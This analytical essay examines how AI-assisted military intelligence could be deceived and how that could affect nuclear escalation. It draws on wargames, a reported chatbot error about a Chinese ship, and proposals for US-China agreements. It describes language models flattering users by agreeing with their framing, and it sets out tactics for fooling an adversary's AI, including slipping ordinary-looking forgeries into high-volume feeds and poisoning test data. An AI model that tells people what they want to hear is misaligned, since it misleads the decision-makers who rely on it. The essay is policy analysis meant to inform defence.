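A language model may give people the answers they want to hear, even though it has no career to protect. Developers train these models partly on human ratings, and people often give higher ratings to answers that match their own views. An officer who asks why a dispersal is probably just an exercise may get several good reasons, and a colleague who asks why it is probably an attack may get equally good ones. This brings back some of the pressure from leaders that software was supposed to remove. A human subordinate can flatter a leader too, but other people can ask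 what the subordinate thought before the meeting, whereas a model may have no settled assessment to recover. Operators can guard against this by asking the question both ways and treating a changed answer as a warning.

A deceiver can exploit a model's tendency to agree with its users without tampering with the system's data. If speeches and private messages persuade a leader that the rival is only conducting a military exercise, the leader's staff will ask the model questions that assume this, and the model may agree.

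Another weakness of models is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a forged order has a 50% chance of fooling any one analyst or model. If five analysts judge it independently, the chance that it fools all five is about 3%. If five headquarters use copies of one model with the same instructions and documents, the chance that it fools all five could be close to 50%. Real analysts are not fully independent either, as the shared assumption of 1973 shows, but an intelligence service can hire people with different training and let them argue.

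Heuer proposed competing teams, a devil's advocate, and perhaps a permanent staff to argue that the evidence was planted. It isn't clear that a service can get the same benefit by giving copies of one model different roles. In another study summarised by Markowitz and Levine, telling a model to act as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or its tendency to accept statements as true. Using models from different developers would probably produce more useful disagreement, unless all of them were given the same forged file.

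### When people trust the machine and when they don't

A government will use people and software together, so how well it detects deception depends on which judgment it follows when the two disagree. Research on automation bias suggests that people will defer to the software too often, but players in a nuclear-crisis exercise trusted human sources more.

Most experiments on automation bias have not involved soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the general public, and reports what it calls the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The military group was less prone to the bias, and its trust in AI matched the AI's performance more closely. The paper suggests that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce automation bias. This is reassuring, but an experiment at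 a military academy can't show how an exhausted watch team would behave more than a week into an alert.

The paper also warns that an organisation can create over-reliance even if none of its members is biased, because its standard procedures might require officers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. RAID's organisers imposed a similar rule for their experiment, requiring Blue's commanders to follow the software's general recommendations and depart from them only when necessary. If a military adopted that rule in a crisis, a deceiver who fooled the software would not need to convince the commander.

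The contrary evidence comes from an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, a California research organisation. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) describe a game in which AI researchers and policy specialists played national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. AI took on more of the work as the game went on. It first combined data, then supported decisions, then came under attack, and finally helped to choose targets. The players had more confidence in human sources than in machine ones, though Wehsener and colleagues did not measure how much more.

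Some players said that leaders already know how much to doubt a human source, but not an algorithm. Others cautioned that people may overestimate how accurate human intelligence is. Policy specialists distrusted systems that were hard to understand, even technically realistic ones. Players worried a great deal about data poisoning, especially when one system combined all the data. A few were willing to leave the AI running during the crisis to check its accuracy, but not to act on its advice.

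An exercise like this shows what people say about AI when they have time to discuss it and experts present to raise doubts. Wehsener and colleagues think that decision-makers with little technical knowledge would probably have produced very different results. The players worried that real leaders would fall into automation bias.

The findings of automation bias and of distrust are compatible if they apply to different jobs. Automation bias seems most likely when someone handles hundreds of routine items, the system is usually right and checking takes longer than agreeing. Officers reviewing more than 300 Maven targets a day are in roughly that position. Distrust seems more likely when a senior adviser meets an unfamiliar system, the stakes are enormous and a human source offers an alternative. This explanation is plausible, but neither study establishes it. If it is right, a government's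 operators could believe the software too easily while its leaders ignore it.

Either mistake can waste much of the benefit of having two checks. Suppose that software catches 60% of planted reports and that an officer reading carefully catches 50%, independently of the software. These figures are illustrative:

| How the reports are checked | Planted reports accepted |
|---|---|
| The officer works alone | 50% |
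| The software works alone | 40% |
| The officer reads everything and heeds every warning from the software | 20% |
| The officer heeds every warning but reads only one in five of the reports the software passes | 36% |
| The officer reads everything but disregards half of the software's warnings | 35% |

Trusting the software too much is almost as harmful here as trusting it too little. The 20% figure also depends on the officer and the software making different mistakes. If the same forgeries fool both, the figure rises towards 40%, and the officer adds almost nothing. The table leaves out genuine reports, and an officer who acts on every warning will reject more of them.

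A deceiver who expects automation bias should aim at the software and keep the false report ordinary, so that it passes unopened among hundreds of others. A high volume of reports helps because it leaves operators less time for each one. If the deceiver expects leaders to distrust the software, the deception also needs a human source. A planted radar signal might not move a sceptical leader, but a turned agent who reports the same thing could, especially if the leader takes the agent for an independent check on the machine.

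Distrust also gives a rival a way to hide real preparations. The rival can use the "cry wolf" tactic on the software or let the other side discover a small act of data poisoning. It can then rely on leaders to dismiss the next accurate warning. Wehsener and colleagues report a fear that leaders would mistrust a system when it was correct and trust it when it was wrong. A rival that knew when leaders had last lost faith in the system could try to time an operation accordingly.

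Technical experts in the exercise preferred using AI to suggest possibilities for people to check, rather than to confirm what people already suspected. When people check the AI's suggestions, a planted signal only prompts an investigation, which may expose the deception if the investigators can reach a source the deceiver doesn't control. When people use AI to confirm their suspicions, officers who already fear an attack may treat the planted signal as proof.

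## Escalation when a deceived assessment is believed

For a war to start after an officer takes a planted signal as proof, someone still has to write up the assessment, someone else has to order forces to act on it, and the other side has to respond with force. There seems to be no public case in which a state fooled a rival's AI and the rival then escalated. The closest evidence is an American mistake from the spring of 2026, in which a false report that no one had planted nearly led to a military operation.

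### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), which relies on four people familiar with the episode.

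An analyst at a US special operations command had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like conventional intelligence (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials called off the operation.

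This was an error, and nobody has reported any deception. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

A forged manifest could have followed the same path. Rewriting the answer as a standard report probably removed signs that would have helped readers tell a chatbot's guess from an analyst's judgement. Readers may also have taken the mix of open sources and intercepts as corroboration, although a single program drew the conclusion. An intelligence official told Tucker that imagery once reserved for specialists now reaches operators alongside dozens or even thousands of other sources, with updates every 15 minutes. That speeds up operations but may leave fewer people to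 question a finding before someone acts on it.

Just before the boarding, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, so they called the boarding off. The published accounts give no reason for the closer look. The case is fairly reassuring if officials make such a check before every boarding, but much less so if this one happened only because an officer was suspicious. Schuler adds that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

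The same check might have missed a forged manifest, because the chatbot could have read it correctly and officials reviewing its work would have found nothing wrong.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but a war would still have required China to answer the boarding with force and the United States to fight back. In 1993 American officials made a similar mistake without AI when they wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. US forces followed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and China protested but did not retaliate militarily. But that inspection followed negotiations, whereas a surprise boarding by armed troops in the middle of a war could easily have led to shooting.

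### Why a rival would want to look more threatening

A state planning an attack has reason to look harmless, but states also have reasons to look more dangerous than they are. One that fears an attack may exaggerate its readiness to deter its enemy, and one that wants concessions may hint that it will use nuclear weapons. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, describes Russian nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine as coercion amplified by deepfakes and false-flag cyber operations. A state may also want its rival to send forces to the wrong place or exhaust them with repeated alerts. A government that already wants a war may hope to provoke the other side into firing first, so that its own allies will join the war.

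Except in that last case, the deceiver wants the rival to be worried but not to attack. But bombers on alert are consistent both with a state that will fight if attacked and with one that is about to attack. Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator after his capture that he had let others think Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction because he feared looking weak to Iran. He meant to deter Iran, but he also strengthened the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, although historians disagree about how much his ambiguity mattered.

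Decoys can have similar side effects, as when a warning system counts a fleet's dummy ships as reinforcements.

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, expects machines to make this problem worse. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, he argues that software would probably be worse than people at understanding signals meant to deter, and especially signals meant to calm a crisis. It might miss that a rival is showing resolve while trying to avoid a fight. Johnson wrote this in 2020, before today's language models, which can at least produce both interpretations when asked. His argument also needs a comparison with human staffs, who misread such signals too, as in Iraq.

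### A false alarm and a first strike

Suppose a rival stages both a bomber dispersal and a burst of radio traffic to look resolute. As in the earlier arithmetic, a system that treats the two signals as independent estimates a 97% chance of attack, when the correct figure is about 11.5%. The staff accepts the estimate, no other source contradicts it in time, and the leader has to decide whether to strike first.

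A simple model shows how much certainty such a decision would need. Let *F* be the damage the state expects to suffer if it strikes first, and *S* the damage if its enemy does. If *p* is the probability that an attack is really coming, waiting has an expected cost of *pS*. Striking costs *F* whether or not the enemy was going to attack. Striking first therefore looks better only if *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. With illustrative figures:

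| Damage if the state strikes first (*F*) | Damage if its enemy strikes first (*S*) | Probability of attack needed to favour striking |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 100 | above 95% |
| 80 | 100 | above 80% |
| 40 | 100 | above 40% |

The top row resembles a contest in which both sides have secure second-strike forces, so striking first hardly helps. In every row, the mistaken estimate of 97% is high enough for a strike and the correct estimate of 11.5% is too low.

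Real leaders have options besides striking and doing nothing, and nobody knows *F* or *S*. Even a "successful" nuclear first strike could kill millions of people and leave the attacker open to retaliation, so leaders have good reasons to demand far more certainty than the model implies they need. The rival wouldn't want a first strike either, since it would be the target.

A false alarm is much more likely to lead to an alert than to a strike. Suppose the deception has a 50% chance of fooling the software and then a 50% chance of getting past the staff, and that this is enough for an alert. The chance of an alert is then 25%. A strike also requires that no other source contradicts the deception, which has a 20% chance, and that a leader who believes it decides to strike, which has a 5% chance. The chance of a strike is therefore 0.25%. These figures are also invented, but each extra condition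 makes a strike less likely.

But the alert is real, and the rival can see it. If each dispersal doubles the odds that the other side assigns to an attack, as in the crisis example, an estimate of 10% rises to 18% after one move, 31% after two and 47% after three. By then both sides are reacting to genuine photographs, and exposing the original fake may not calm them. The estimates stop rising if each side realises that the other is responding to its own moves, because a defensive reply is weak evidence of an intent to attack.

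The Soviet Union built a system with this weakness. Johnson describes VRYAN, a Cold War computer program meant to warn Soviet leaders of an American nuclear strike. Biased data drove a feedback loop that heightened their fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first, though no Soviet strike followed.

### False calm, surprise and overreaction

An attacker that wants to seize territory quickly has the strongest motive to create a false calm. It might hide its preparations or run exercises until the software treats them as normal. The victim's system then reports nothing unusual, its forces stay in their barracks, and the attack succeeds. Johnson adds that sabotaging an early-warning system could leave a nuclear-armed state unaware of an imminent nuclear attack.

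The attacker wants the surprise but not the overreaction that may follow. A government that has just learned its system missed an invasion may assume the system missed other things too. Johnson argues that if the government can't tell what the attacker intends, it may conclude that the real target is its nuclear deterrent. A successful deception also makes the attacker harder to believe when it then says its aims are limited.

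The October 1973 war offers some reassurance. By one aide's later account, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, suggested on the second day that the country prepare a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Surprise may have prompted the suggestion, but it didn't determine her decision.

States also differ in which mistake they fear more. According to Johnson, Chinese planners worry most about mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one, because they doubt that their warning systems could cope with a disarming American strike. The United States generally worries more about mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one. If the software reflects these priorities, it would be easier to deceive China's into classifying a conventional weapon as nuclear, and America's into classifying a nuclear weapon as conventional.

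### A strike on the wrong target

A state usually misleads a rival about a target to make it waste missiles on an empty building. A more ruthless government might want its enemy to hit civilians and lose international support. A third country might want the strike to hit another power's ship or embassy.

To achieve this, the deceiver has to get a false label into the target records or prevent the correction of an old one. The rival then has to strike without checking the record against recent evidence. The strike on the school in Minab shows how such a failure can happen by accident. Investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its systems did not share information, according to the Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A deceiver with access to those systems might only have to hide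 such a note.

Escalation then depends on whether the victims believe the strike was deliberate. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists, after the CIA identified the wrong building as the target. China's government refused to accept that the bombing was an accident, and crowds attacked the US embassy in Beijing, but China did not respond with force. China might find restraint harder if an American missile mistakenly hit one of its warships during a crisis over Taiwan.

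A government whose AI has been deceived would also struggle to prove it. Releasing the evidence might reveal how its targeting works, and other states would have reason to doubt the claim because a government that had not been deceived could use the same excuse.

### A third party that provokes two rivals

During the Cold War, strategists feared a "catalytic nuclear war", in which a small or new nuclear power deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to a review from the Arms Control Association, Johnson's later book adds that states without nuclear weapons, or non-state groups, might use AI for the same purpose. A terrorist group might hope that two enemies destroy each other, and a weak state might want a powerful ally to fight its neighbour.

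In Johnson's imagined case, a third party leaks false satellite images or location data to an open-source platform during a crisis between State A and State B. The material seems to show suspicious movements by State A's mobile nuclear launchers. State B can't verify the material with confidence, and its public demands action. State B escalates because it believes an attack is coming.

Even a crude fake news article has drawn a nuclear threat. In December 2016 a website published an invented Israeli threat against Pakistan. Pakistan's defence minister evidently believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that his country was a nuclear power too. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* uses the incident to illustrate the danger. The minister moved no missiles, and the matter ended after Israel's defence ministry said that the report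 was fictitious.

In 2017 someone sent false phone and social-media alerts ordering American military families and civilian staff to leave South Korea. Johnson cites this as an early case of information attack. The alerts could have been more dangerous than the tweet if people had obeyed them. North Korea could sensibly treat a sudden departure of families as a sign of war, as the departure of Soviet families was in 1973. The deceiver would have needed to fool only the families, because North Korean observers would then have recorded a genuine evacuation.

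This route still works only if State B's own satellites fail to show the truth, its analysts ignore who might benefit from the deception, and it disbelieves State A's denial. Johnson notes that India, Pakistan and North Korea have fewer satellites and long-distance sensors than the United States, so they may find it harder to disprove a fake. But both rivals have a reason to expose a third party, a shared interest they lack when one of them is the deceiver.

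### Whether false evidence shortens deliberation

Writers on nuclear decision-making often argue that fabricated evidence will leave leaders less time to think. Johnson points out that operators at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace command, have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an incoming attack. Checking a sophisticated fake takes time they may not have. A viral fake can also create public pressure to respond before the checking is finished. Johnson thinks the main danger is that AI will tempt leaders to act confidently when they should be cautious.

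*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, warns that a deepfake could convince a nuclear-armed leader that a first strike was under way. An AI-supported intelligence platform could also raise a false alarm about an enemy mobilisation. The essay cites a 2022 deepfake in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and a 2023 fake of Vladimir Putin announcing a full mobilisation. Neither caused the kind of military response the essay warns about. Both leaders were able to deny the videos, but a leader in a bunker with broken communications might not be.

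The three-minute limit comes from the speed of missiles, which a forged document can't change, but a deceiver can invent a deadline. A fake order for an attack "at dawn" gives the target a few hours to act, while an undated order leaves time to investigate.

AI may also give leaders more time to decide. Johnson accepts that it could do so through better warning and faster analysis. In a Taiwan crisis game that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, players slowed down to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Players in a game do not face a real attack, but this is some evidence that AI advice does not always hurry people.

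The claim that leaders would act on a single assessment is even weaker for decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that neither democratic nor authoritarian leaders will hand such decisions to AI. It cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", and notes that Chinese rules reserve launch authority for the chairman of the Central Military Commission. This answers the fear that a machine will launch the missiles, but a leader who keeps full authority could still order a launch after reading a false summary.

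The usual historical example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as American missiles. He judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* says a retaliatory strike would almost certainly have followed if he had reported an attack. That seems too strong, because other officers, radar crews and political leaders would still have had to act. Smaller operations require fewer such steps. The ship case suggests that one report can put aircraft in the air, though nobody has said how senior the official who approved the plan was.

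### What could stop the escalation

The most direct remedy is confirmation from a source the deceiver doesn't control. Petrov knew that Soviet ground radars had not confirmed the satellites' warning, and the United States likewise looks for agreement between satellites and radar. Tian Feng, a Chinese AI specialist whom Feng quotes, draws the same lesson from the ship case, saying that analysts should keep checking information against multiple sources. For the ship, that might have meant port records or an agent who saw the loading, rather than a second chatbot reading the same manifest. Independent confirmation works best for physical questions, such as whether missiles are flying, and less well for questions of intent, such as whether a dispersal is defensive, which radar can't confirm.

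Delay gives such checks time to work. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, one lesson that four decades of arms-control scholarship drew from the Petrov case is the need to "protect the interval between alert and action". Waiting another day to board a cargo ship would usually do little harm, because a warship can follow it. A government that waits while missiles approach could lose its command centres, so it has to make delay possible beforehand by building forces that can survive a first strike. Delay can also help an attacker whose victim is receiving accurate warnings, and it achieves nothing if officials spend the time rereading the same planted report.

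Talking to the rival is most promising when a third party is responsible for the deception. Johnson acknowledges that State A might end his imagined crisis by reassuring State B through diplomatic or private channels. A bare denial is weak evidence, because a government planning an attack would deny it too. State A would do better to offer something State B can check, such as bringing its launchers into the open when State B's satellite passes over. State B may hesitate to ask, since asking would reveal what it has seen.

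The other side also has to answer when called. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. Shen Yi, a Fudan University professor whom Feng also quotes, wants the two countries to set up mechanisms that stop technical failures from becoming security crises, without sharing military models or sensitive data. Feng's newspaper, the Global Times, is state-run and has an interest in making the Americans look careless, but the proposal is sensible.

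A government that can neither confirm nor dismiss a report can start with steps it can undo, such as sending a reconnaissance aircraft or following the ship. But a reversible step may still look to the rival like preparation for war. Dispersing bombers, for example, is easy to reverse but adds to the spiral of alerts. Quietly putting more analysts on duty avoids this because the rival cannot photograph it. In the ship case, commanders could recall the aircraft after takeoff, but they could not have undone a gunfight on the deck.

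## Escalation when deception fails or no assessment is trusted

A rival's deception doesn't always work. On 15 February 2022, Russia announced that some of its troops near Ukraine were returning to base, and it released video of tanks leaving Crimea. American officials answered that Russia had added as many as 7,000 troops near the border. Exposing the false withdrawal may have kept some governments from relaxing, but Russia didn't need surprise to attack, and it invaded the following week.

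More ruses would fail, and could lead to escalation, if AI were very hard to deceive. If nobody could check the AI, governments would doubt true reports along with false ones.

### When deception fails

Reliable warning should make a surprise attack less tempting, because a first strike is more likely to succeed when the victim doesn't detect it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, argues that AI could reduce the chance of a warning system missing an incoming attack. Like Johnson, Messmer (2025) says in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that better warning could also give leaders more time.

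Better detection software would also make honest reassurance more convincing. As an invented example, suppose a government puts the chance of attack at 30% and asks its rival to show that its missile launchers are still in their garages. A peaceful rival would do so 80% of the time. If a rival preparing to attack could pass the check with dummies 60% of the time, a successful check would lower the estimate only to about 24%. If better software cut that 60% to 5%, the estimate would fall to about 3%. A peaceful government might therefore want its rival to have good sensors.

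A leader whose bluff fails can back down or replace the bluff with something real and more dangerous. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about a missile force that barely existed. Satellite photographs helped American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 intercontinental missile launchers by September 1961, and a Pentagon official publicly described American superiority the next month. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about his motives, which included protecting Cuba, but making up for the exposed weakness was probably one of them.

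### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Software that can't be fooled about bombers may also be hard to fool about the second-strike force. Most nuclear powers hide part of that force underwater in submarines, and Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move between concealed sites.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out both sides of the debate over whether AI will find mobile missile launchers and missile submarines. Drones could watch the launchers for long periods while algorithms combined their images with other intelligence almost in real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way out. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) described a growing American ability to attack other states' mobile nuclear forces. Bradbury,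 Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, argued that keeping missile submarines hidden might become an "insuperable" task.

Other researchers disagree about submarines. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, AI and advanced acoustics in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, offered a real but gradual improvement. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are quieter than much of the ocean around them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other.

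An attacker also has to find nearly everything at once. Horowitz notes that it would have to track launchers across a large country, pass their positions to its own forces and hit them before they moved. If each search succeeds or fails independently, the chance of finding a whole force looks like this:

| Chance of finding each one | Chance of finding all 10 submarines | Chance of finding all 100 mobile launchers |
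|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | almost zero |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A shared flaw, such as a type of netting that defeats the classifier, would make the attacker more likely to find either everything or far too little. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation. Winter-Levy said that a single submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

The same odds can deter an attacker and still frighten the defender. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, it runs a 63% risk that at least one survives, which most leaders would find intolerable. But the defender faces a 37% chance of losing every launcher. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that a state may behave differently in a crisis simply because it believes its arsenal is vulnerable.

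That belief could push the state to disperse its launchers, hand launch authority to local commanders, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. In the cost model for a first strike, it could also lower the threshold for striking from 95% certainty of an attack to 40%. An accurate system on one side can therefore make the other side more vulnerable to its own false alarms.

History is mildly reassuring. The United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, according to Winter-Levy, and no first strike followed. But the Soviet Union also had many land-based missiles, so the case is less informative about a country with a small arsenal.

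The disagreement is largely about whether the hider has time to respond. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, compares Chinese, Russian and American submarines and, by Winter-Levy's account, expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, so a country with a lead in AI might build a force for a disarming strike before its rival could build the countermeasures. AI is improving so quickly that a 20-year forecast is less certain than the physics of seawater.

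Public examples of AI tracking show more about visible forces than hidden ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* describes companies that used AI and open data to catalogue American aircraft and carrier groups before the attack on Iran. One of them, MizarVision, also claims to have tracked the American build-up near Venezuela "months in advance". Yet analysts told the newspaper that the operation to capture President Nicolás Maduro surprised Beijing. If both accounts are right, finding the forces did not reveal when the United States would use them.

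### How hiding can calm a crisis

Concealment can reduce the pressure to fire early. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and its enemy has 200 warheads to use against them. The enemy can aim two at each launcher. If the state adds 300 convincing dummies, the enemy can hit only half of the 400 targets, and about 50 real launchers survive on average. The state can then risk waiting when a warning is doubtful.

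The methods can be cheap. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined Winter-Levy in the interview, mentioned netting over roads and movement at night or under cloud. Driving faster also helps. A launcher that can go in any direction at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,000 square kilometres after half an hour, and doubling its speed quadruples that area. The real gain would be smaller because roads limit where it can go. At sea, a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. It can also use new underwater sensors to protect its own submarines, especially if it keeps them near home, as Russia and China do.

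Even data poisoning might help here. Winter-Levy suggested that a state could distort its missile tests so that a rival's missile-defence software learned the wrong patterns. This would preserve the state's ability to retaliate.

Deception about where the weapons are is therefore very different from deception about whether an attack is coming. But the rival also watches the same trucks for signs of an attack. A government that hides its launchers to protect them also makes it harder to prove that they have returned to base, and 300 dummies leaving their garages during a crisis could look like a general dispersal. Decoys are probably safest when they are a routine sight in peacetime. Lalwani also mentioned attacking satellites to open gaps in their coverage. That might save launchers but would be provocative, and a rival that lost coverage in a crisis could easily expect an attack.

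### When nobody knows what to believe

Governments can dismiss a true warning even when they have seen the evidence. Before February 2022, the United States told its allies that Russia would invade Ukraine. French intelligence could see the same troops but judged an invasion unlikely because conquering Ukraine would do Russia so much harm. Some people also doubted American intelligence because they remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. If an AI system had written the American assessment, and forged reports had already fooled that system, the doubters would have had another good reason to reject the assessment.

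Horowitz's theory is that users often trust a new technology too much at first, and may later trust it too little after it has improved. He calls this later period a "trust gap". He says the evidence on AI in nuclear systems is too thin to test the theory. If it is right, a government could overrate its software in one crisis and dismiss an accurate warning from it in the next.

Distrusting a warning system is sometimes right. Messmer recounts that Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because the system was new and showed only five missiles, fewer than he expected in a real attack. The same reasoning would have been wrong if the United States had launched a small attack.

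The same problem affects concessions. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops. The following month Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, suggested that Gorbachev might be using a "peace offensive" to make trouble within the Western alliance. Other governments could watch the tanks leave, which helped to resolve doubts about the cuts. If even sincere openness comes to look staged, as Geist and Blumenthal fear, this kind of evidence will lose its persuasive force. A government that withdraws real launchers has little reason to withdraw more if its rival believes they were dummies.

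Two leaders who share the same doubts may still do opposite things. Suppose each puts the chance of attack at 20% and trusts no new report enough to change that estimate. Going on alert does 5 units of harm, counting money, fatigue and risk. If an attack comes, being unprepared does an extra 10 units of harm to a leader with hidden submarines, but 60 to a leader whose missiles are exposed. The expected harm from waiting is 2 units for the first leader, who therefore delays, and 12 for the second, who therefore goes on alert. Temperament or a recent failure could also lead them to different choices.

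States can reduce delay by deciding on responses beforehand. Kunertova recommends that NATO agree on what would trigger a response and give commanders advance authority to act when time is short. This could prevent paralysis, but it would also let a planted signal set off an agreed response before anyone had examined the signal.

Geist and Blumenthal think such a world would be more anxious but would not favour attack or defence. Good deception can help an attacker achieve surprise or a defender survive. It can make an attacker aim at the wrong place, but it does not protect against strikes that hit. Countries would therefore no longer be able to judge whether attack or defence had the advantage, and they would spend more on vigilance and exhaust their forces by keeping them ready.

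Their argument doesn't settle whether war would become more likely. A cautious government that can't tell what its enemy is hiding may decide not to attack. An optimistic one may assume that the enemy has little to hide, and one that is vulnerable to attack may be afraid to wait. The outcome probably depends more on second-strike forces than on how anxious governments are on average. Horowitz likewise expects states to take fewer dangerous risks with AI if they trust their second-strike forces.

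### The CSIS games of 2023

Very few experiments have tested any of this. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports the closest one, which took place in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised "Green State", which had promised to defend a small ally, Orange State, against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. Green and Purple both had second-strike forces.

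The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its military and government. The other knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple used it. Their briefings were otherwise identical. Purple's moves followed a script that worsened the crisis in each of three rounds, whatever the players did.

In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options. Players who knew about Purple's AI and those who didn't showed no statistically significant difference in how forcefully they responded. But those who didn't know chose more middle-strength options (60% of their choices, compared with 36% in the other group), and their discussions suggest that they were probing to find out what Purple could do.

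Purple then carried out limited strikes that killed about 20 of Orange's troops and four Green advisers. To slow Purple down, players who knew about its AI talked about deceiving its situation-assessment system, the software that helped its leaders understand the crisis. The other group preferred to destroy weapons. The groups' preferences did not differ significantly either.

The clearest result came in the third round, after Purple had hit airfields, ports, satellites and early-warning radars and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players who didn't understand Purple's AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional attacks, hoping that a heavy attack would end the fighting, while the other group kept its strikes limited. Both groups rated the risk of nuclear escalation similarly.

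CSIS takes the results as evidence that AI doesn't automatically make crises worse, but the sample is too small to support much confidence in that conclusion. Even if nine of 15 players in one group had chosen an option and only four of 14 in the other, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. Players within a group also discussed their choices, so their answers weren't independent. The game varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but it did not test what they would do if they suspected that their own AI had been deceived.

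No later published game seems to have repeated the comparison. Kunertova's 2026 study included a workshop in which experts ranked responses to a hypothetical attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and considered it unacceptable to disable electronics with a nuclear burst. Electronic warfare can include false signals, so these experts may regard deceiving an enemy's sensors as a fairly mild step, though the targeted country might not.

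Kunertova also advises NATO to "deter by ambiguity" by keeping its sensitive AI systems opaque to adversaries. This would make the systems harder to rehearse against. But if the third round of the CSIS game is a guide, a rival that can't understand NATO's AI may attack with more force once fighting begins.

### What rivals could agree on

The simplest idea is for rivals to leave each other's nuclear warning and command systems alone. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes two versions from an unofficial dialogue. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to attack those systems autonomously. As described, both proposals address attacks that AI starts without a human decision,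 so neither would prohibit a general from ordering hackers to put false tracks into a warning radar.

A ban on all interference would be stronger, and rivals that want to avoid war have good reason to accept it, since a blinded nuclear power is dangerous to everyone. The ban would still permit dummy launchers and staged radio traffic, which mislead a sensor without interfering with it. Militaries may also find the ban hard to obey. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. An attack meant for the conventional side could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

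Existing pledges don't prevent decisions based on false assessments. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Messmer would extend this to all nuclear-armed states. But a human who relied on a false assessment to make that decision would still be keeping the pledge.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the channel was for "SI incidents", short for super intelligence. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification, so she treats them as confidence-building measures, which are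 voluntary steps to make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than as arms control.

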